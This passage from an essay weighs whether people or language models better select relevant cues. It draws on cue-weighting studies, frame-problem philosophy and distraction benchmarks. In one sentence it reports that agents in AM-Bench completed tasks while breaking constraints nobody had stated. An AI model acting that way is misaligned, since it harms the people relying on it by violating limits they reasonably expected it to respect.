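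*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. The judges had the recommendation as well as anything they noticed themselves, so they could act on relevant facts the algorithm lacked. When they overruled it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and their decisions to overrule were mostly no better than random. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. Forbidding judges to overrule it would lose whatever that 10% contribute, but letting every judge overrule it freely would allow many overrides based on facts that don't justify them.

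### Language models and people

The formulas in these contests used a few numbers that people had chosen in advance. A language model can read the same case notes as a professional, so comparisons on equal inputs are easier to arrange. The chest radiograph and sequential diagnosis studies described earlier came close to equal inputs, although the radiologists had sharper images than the models and the physicians had to work without their usual reference sources. People and models get the same grids in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the games don't test professional experience.

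Giving the model and the person the same inputs is the right way to test which combines information better, but it doesn't show which would do better at work, where a radiologist also knows the patient's history and can phone a colleague. Comparing their accuracy also doesn't show whether they relied on the same cues, which the lens model measures.

Weighted sums of cues predict people's judgements fairly well, according to research summarised in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), but people differ in their weights and apply them inconsistently. The paper also cites evidence that people become less consistent as the number of cues increases, whereas Karelaia and Hogarth found no such correlation across their tasks. Language models are often more consistent than people when they label data. People have only partial insight into their own weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*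 (2026) notes that the weights people report often differ from those researchers infer from their judgements, although some of the difference may come from inconsistency or from researchers measuring the wrong cues.

Models sometimes use cues much as people do. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) examines judgements about whether someone has broken a rule. For example, an ambulance in a park that bans vehicles would violate the rule's text but perhaps not its purpose. Human participants and language models judged the same short stories, and the rule's text and purpose affected both groups' answers. On one set of stories, the models unexpectedly favoured the text. Changing the instructions or the answer scale altered the models' judgements but did not remove the overall pattern. The study tested ordinary people's intuitions, so it does not show how the models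 compare with trained lawyers.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared ten language models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini first reduced each case to 45 yes-or-no features, on matters such as delays and access to a lawyer. The models then decided the cases from these features, whereas the court had decided from the cases themselves. A regression on the features predicted the court's decisions only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.714, which suggests that much of what mattered to the court was missing from the features.

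Weller and Barkett measured the similarity between the court's weights and each model's with the formula used for G above. Similarity ranged from 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini to −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model from the same family, and was close to zero or negative for four of the ten models. Models with weights closer to the court's were generally more accurate. GPT-5.4-mini may have had an advantage because it had also coded the features. When the instructions described the court's weights, similarity rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models could apply the court's weights when given them, but did not arrive at them unaided.

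Loan decisions gave a different result. Five of the models judged German loan applicants from 20 attributes in a well-known dataset. Weller and Barkett treat the dataset's labels of good and bad risk as the bank's decisions. They used the same attributes to model the bank, but a loan officer might have known more about an applicant. On a balanced set, the models were right 44% to 54% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 71.5% for a regression. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy differed by only about four percentage points.

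When told the bank's weights, the models relied more on applicants' checking accounts and the length of the loan, but not on applicants' sex and marital status or whether they were foreign workers. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models resisted using these attributes or were bad at adopting the bank's policy. A difference from human decisions may be desirable here, because the bank's past decisions may have been discriminatory. The models' reports of their own weights were also unreliable, much like people's. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although the models' decisions overall depended on it slightly less than the bank's did.

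*Represented but misread* (2026) tests several small models with public parameters against the truth instead of against human judgement. One task was to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a chat message. For four of the models, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. A negative G means the models tended to use the cues backwards. For example, Gemma 3 12B treated long words and adjectives as signs of an AI author, although people used more of both in these chats. OLMo 2 did not show this pattern and had a G of 0.37.

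In the same study, models asked to detect fake reviews treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although these features had almost no relation to the truth (a correlation of 0.03). They ignored the most informative single cue, how often a review used words such as "I" and "my" (an absolute correlation of 0.33). Probes trained on the models' activations weighted the cues almost exactly in line with their actual relation to the truth, with a G of 0.97 to 0.99. Some agreement was inevitable because the probes learned from the true labels, but they could not have learned these weights if the activations had lacked the information. As with the earlier probes, the information was decodable, but the models did not use it well in their answers.

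## Weighing the claim that only people know what to ignore

In most comparisons between people and formulas, someone had already chosen which cues to record. A fire commander has no such list and could observe thousands of things about a burning building, but attends to only a few. Several philosophers and psychologists argue that machines can't select what matters, or can't do it the way people do. Their arguments rest on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

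### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, described the frame problem in 1969 while working out how to represent actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example. A program has one rule about painting objects and another about moving them. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

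Its programmers could add a rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so a program with M actions and N properties would need almost M × N such rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules. A simpler approach would be to assume that nothing changes without evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because adding new facts never invalidates an earlier conclusion. Logicians have since developed systems in which it can, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this narrow version of the problem is more or less solved.

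A wider problem remains. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces it with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The second works out the consequences of its plan before acting. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and started another proof, when the bomb explodes. The designers program the third to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it is still listing the ones to ignore when the bomb explodes.

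The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this difficulty is very general, because anything a thinker knows could turn out to matter.

1. Any known fact could be relevant to a decision.
2. A machine can find out whether a fact is relevant only by examining it.
3. A machine with as much knowledge as a person has too many facts to examine before it must act.
4. Therefore, such a machine can't reliably find the relevant facts in time.

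The second premise is the easiest to attack. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins without reading billions of pages, because it built an index beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but replies that an index doesn't explain how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant.

A better reply is that a network learns to separate the relevant from the irrelevant during training, by giving some combinations of inputs more influence than others. Once trained, it passes its inputs through a fixed set of weights, which takes the same time whether it learned from ten thousand examples or ten million. A language model processes every word of its prompt, but it doesn't search one by one through everything it learned in training.

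Programmers long tried to write rules for recognising cats by features such as ears and whiskers, but these rules don't work when the ears are out of view. Networks learned to recognise cats from examples and, like most people, can't fully explain how they do it. Some writers therefore liken learned networks to intuition and hand-written programs to logic. The comparison fairly describes how the two work, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to ignore the right things.

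Dennett's essay suggests a reply. In the 1970s, some researchers gave machines "scripts" that directed them to whatever usually mattered in a given kind of situation. Dennett regards this as solving a machine's likely frame problems in advance, and objects that these machines could not recover when a situation departed from the script. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) raises a related objection, that language models are tied to their original training data while language keeps changing, and calls this the "prediction frame problem". A small example is the model that learned to tell cows from camels by the background and to ignore the animal's shape.

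So training removes the need for a machine to check every fact, but the machine might still ignore the wrong facts in a new situation. Dennett also complained that only a designer could repair a faulty script, which is less true of newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which could replace a failed rule in the middle of a game.

The first premise also sets a standard that people may not meet. Fodor modelled ordinary thought on science, where a discovery in one field can unexpectedly bear on another. Peter Carruthers objects in *On Fodor's Problem* that science is public, relies on written records and can take centuries, while a person thinks alone, in seconds or minutes. Pinker similarly argues in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that Fodor credits common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia. If people don't consider everything that could be relevant, a machine needn't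 do so to match them.

Fodor replied that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how people decide where to stop looking. Carruthers concedes that the problem remains, though he thinks it becomes more manageable. But the explanation of human thought then has a gap too, so Dennett calls the frame problem everyone's problem and not just AI's. That gap is a weak basis for claiming that people have an ability that machines must lack.

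### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, began from a similar difficulty. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If it is making tea, what matters is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, what matters is the shelf where the cup stood. A programmer could write rules for what matters in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context from its relevant features, and deciding which features are relevant would take another rule and a broader context, and so on without end. People cope with changing contexts all the time, so Dreyfus concluded that they don't follow such rules to do so.

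Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. In Dreyfus's view, skilled people respond directly to what matters because they are familiar with how the world behaves. Klein's fire commanders fit this description.

This is a strong argument against writing down every rule of relevance, but a trained network doesn't need to select a rule before responding to a context. Dreyfus favoured a theory of the brain that is closer to a trained network than to a list of rules. In that theory, past experience shapes a set of stable activity patterns, and the pattern the brain settles into classifies the possible responses. However, networks do contain representations, including the features for Texas that helped Claude 3.5 Haiku name a state capital, so they still face the frame problem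 if representations of any kind cause it.

Dreyfus also complained that some robots without stored descriptions of the world still responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant. Networks that rely on shortcuts are open to the same complaint. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Dreyfus didn't explain how people work out what matters in an unfamiliar context. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether a machine could do it too. His argument is evidence against only one way of building an intelligent machine.

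### Heuristics for an uncertain world

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studied the take-the-best heuristic, thinks methods that learn from large amounts of data work best when the future resembles the past. He argues that when the future is uncertain, old data can mislead, and a heuristic that ignores most of it may do better.

For example, suppose a hospital forecasts its weekly flu admissions, which vary independently around a usual level with a standard deviation of 10. If that level is stable, the average of the past 25 weeks estimates it with an expected squared error of 10²/25 = 4, while last week's figure alone has an expected squared error of 100. But if the level rose by 30 five weeks ago, only five of the 25 weeks reflect the new level. The average is then 24 too low in expectation, and its expected squared error rises to 24² + 4 = 580, while that of last week's figure is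 still 100.

Ignoring 24 of the 25 weeks therefore reduces the error after the change but increases it before. But a computer can use last week's figure as easily as a person can, and computers ran the heuristics in most of the contests described earlier. Averaging the last five weeks also works better here than this simplest rule, with an error of only 20, although it requires knowing roughly when the level changed.

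Gigerenzer's argument supports using simple methods in uncertain conditions, whether a person or a machine applies them. It would give people an advantage only if they were also better at recognising when the world has changed and at choosing a method that suits the change. Sometimes they are, as with the professor's broken leg, but people also often see an exception where there isn't one, as the bail judges did.

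### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith instead distinguishes reckoning from judgement. As Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* describes it, reckoning means manipulating representations. Early AI did this with a few strongly related variables and long chains of logic. Newer systems use very many weakly related variables and shallow inference, which makes them good at tasks such as recognising faces. Judgement also requires telling how things appear from how they are, having something at stake, and caring about getting it right. Current AI systems have no such commitment to the world, so on this view they reckon but don't judge.

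If a cup of coffee seemed to jump two inches into the air by itself, a sensible person would suspect that she had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, because she checks her perceptions against what is possible.

Part of this claim is about behaviour, which researchers can test. The models that produced mirages did badly by this standard, since they didn't check whether there was an image. Astra did check some of its predictions against the screen in the maze game, which is a simple way of holding a model to account. Passing such tests would not satisfy Cantwell Smith, because a system could pass any number of them without caring about anything.

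It is less clear that a system must care about the world to ignore the right things. A thermostat cares about nothing and ignores everything except temperature, but its designer chose what it ignores. Cantwell Smith's best point is about cases where nobody has made that choice. He imagines a child who lets something terrible happen and protests that she did everything she was told. No list of instructions can include everything that matters. The agents in AM-Bench failed in much the same way when they completed tasks but broke constraints that nobody had mentioned. However, they could have avoided some of these failures by asking a question, and training can make models ask better questions, so it is hard to attribute the failures to a lack of commitment.

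### Six features of intuition

In *Can AI have intuition?*, Bas and Dörfler (2024) define intuition by six features that scholars attribute to it, argue that AI has none of them, and conclude that AI currently can't have intuition.

| Feature | In people | Why AI lacks it, according to Bas and Dörfler |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid | A person bypasses the steps to an answer | AI carries out the steps, only very fast |
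| Alogical | The leap neither follows nor breaks the rules of logic | Each step must connect to the next |
| Tacit | Nobody understands how the leap happens | People could trace the calculation in principle |
| Holistic | It takes in the whole situation and all of a person's experience | AI only adds up details |
| Certain | It comes with a feeling of being right | AI can't doubt, so it can't be certain |
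| Spontaneous | The answer arrives without conscious effort | AI needs a command or program to start |

The first two rows depend on what counts as a step. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without carrying the 1, so a network can bypass the steps that a person would write down. It still does other calculations, but a person's brain presumably also does a lot of work before producing an intuition. If the brain's work doesn't count as steps, Bas and Dörfler need a reason to count the network's calculations as steps.

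If intuition must be something nobody understands, as in the third row, fully explaining how the intensive care nurses detected infections would mean that their skill had never been intuition, even though they would be just as good at it.

Certainty and spontaneity concern how an intuition feels and how it begins, so a machine could lack both and still answer correctly. Bas and Dörfler note that a feeling of knowing is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Their conclusion follows if one accepts their definition and description of AI. But they also advise against relying on AI for things people do intuitively, such as judging whether a pattern matters. To support that advice, they would need evidence that people do these things better than AI.

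In *Paging Dr. Bot*, Dworkin (2023) describes two cases from his own medical practice. In one, an elderly Lebanese woman he was examining for a possible stroke couldn't name the current or previous American president. Seeing his concern, she told him American politics didn't interest her, but she could name all the kings of France. Dworkin realised her mind was sound. He credits his intuition and claims that AI would have diagnosed a mental impairment.

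Dworkin didn't test this claim on any AI system, and his story supports it only weakly. The patient's explanation was a new and highly relevant input, and until she gave it, Dworkin was making the same mistake he expects a machine to make. A fair test would give a model her explanation too. Dworkin also regards intuition as metaphysical, beyond the reach of any objective study of material reality. If he is right, a correct diagnosis would not show that a model had intuition, but there would also be no reason to expect a model without intuition to get the diagnosis wrong.

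### Adding irrelevant information to a problem

Part of the dispute is easy to test. Researchers add an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem and check whether a model still solves it. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that was right before and wrong afterward was probably distracted by the added sentence, unless its answers vary at random.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduced a widely used set of such problems, called GSM-IC. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) used it to test a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The extra sentence made the model much less accurate, especially when it was on the same topic as the problem. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently help. Having it first extract the relevant parts of the problem and then solve what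 was left raised accuracy by about 12% for random sentences and 10% for sentences on the same topic. The model could therefore often identify what was irrelevant, but didn't reliably ignore it while solving the problem.

In 2024, researchers at Apple created GSM-NoOp, a set of math word problems whose extra details seem more relevant. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total, although the size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many there are.

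The added details should be hard to dismiss but must not change the answer. If a problem asks how many mangoes Rina has left, a sentence about the weather is easy to dismiss, and "Her brother took five mangoes" might change the answer. "Her brother has five mangoes" is harder to dismiss than the weather because it gives a number of the right kind. *DAGGER* (2026) describes a test in Bangla (Bengali) that uses this last kind of sentence. The added quantities concern people, places or events connected with the original problem, so a model can't filter them out by topic alone. A language model proposes only the extra sentences and where to insert them, which leaves the original wording intact.

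More recent models still have trouble with such details. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested models on school math problems in Bangla. The two best performers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, both lost about 20% of their accuracy when the researchers added two irrelevant details. The loss may be smaller in newer versions of both models, and it might also have been smaller in English.

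Reasoning at length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines how Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, handles simple arithmetic problems with misleading additions. One problem begins with a cat and a dog, then adds a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The researchers measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of the text as it produces the next word. The model gave far more attention to the irrelevant text when its answers were wrong than when they were right. The irrelevant text may have misled the model, but a difficult problem might also cause both the wrong answer and the extra attention to irrelevant text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the attention and see whether the answers improved.

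*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found something similar with images. Models with extra training in reasoning generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were based on, and their wrong answers were also more likely to mention these objects. Reasoning models tend to write more, so they have more chances to mention anything, but the paper reports that they often treated the irrelevant object as evidence. It argues that further reasoning can then amplify the mistake.

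Dennett's second and third robots failed because they ran out of time while working through irrelevant facts. The models finish, but they sometimes give an irrelevant fact too much weight, as one would expect if training had taught them imperfectly what to ignore.

### Comparing distraction in people

Few of these experiments include people, so they don't show that people are better at ignoring irrelevant facts. The GSM-IC paper cites research on how irrelevant information disrupts arithmetic in inattentive children, so such information can distract people too. A proper comparison would give people and models the same problems, with and without an irrelevant sentence, and measure how much accuracy each group loses.

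*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) shows how researchers could arrange this. In the study, 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 with experience of mathematics competitions worked on 125 versions of combinatorics problems. They were split into five groups of seven, and each group received a different pack of 25 problems with an even mix of the kinds of version. The paper compared the best model with the top five students in each group. Using the best performers on both sides makes sense for measuring how well each can do, but a study of distraction should also include typical people.

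Even a good comparison of this kind would cover only problems where somebody has already decided what is irrelevant. Dennett quotes a harder case from McCarthy. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking to a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out, but most people understand that a bridge isn't allowed. If the same group were really stranded, looking for a bridge would be sensible.

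Researchers can also test this kind of relevance. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) asks language models about the frame problem in a written question. But explaining what to ignore is different from ignoring it, as the experiment with Llama 2 showed. A better test would give a model many ordinary tasks in which the relevant facts change without warning, and score what it does.

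Such tests can show how well a model performs and whether a person would do better on the same tasks, but not whether judgement requires understanding or commitment. If a model ignored every irrelevant sentence and found every relevant one, Cantwell Smith could still deny that it had judgement, because it had nothing at stake. Experiments can bear on this disagreement about what judgement is only when someone predicts that a lack of commitment will cause a particular mistake. For example, an experimenter could show a model a video of a coffee cup that jumps by itself and check whether its output expresses doubt about the video or only reports that the cup jumped.
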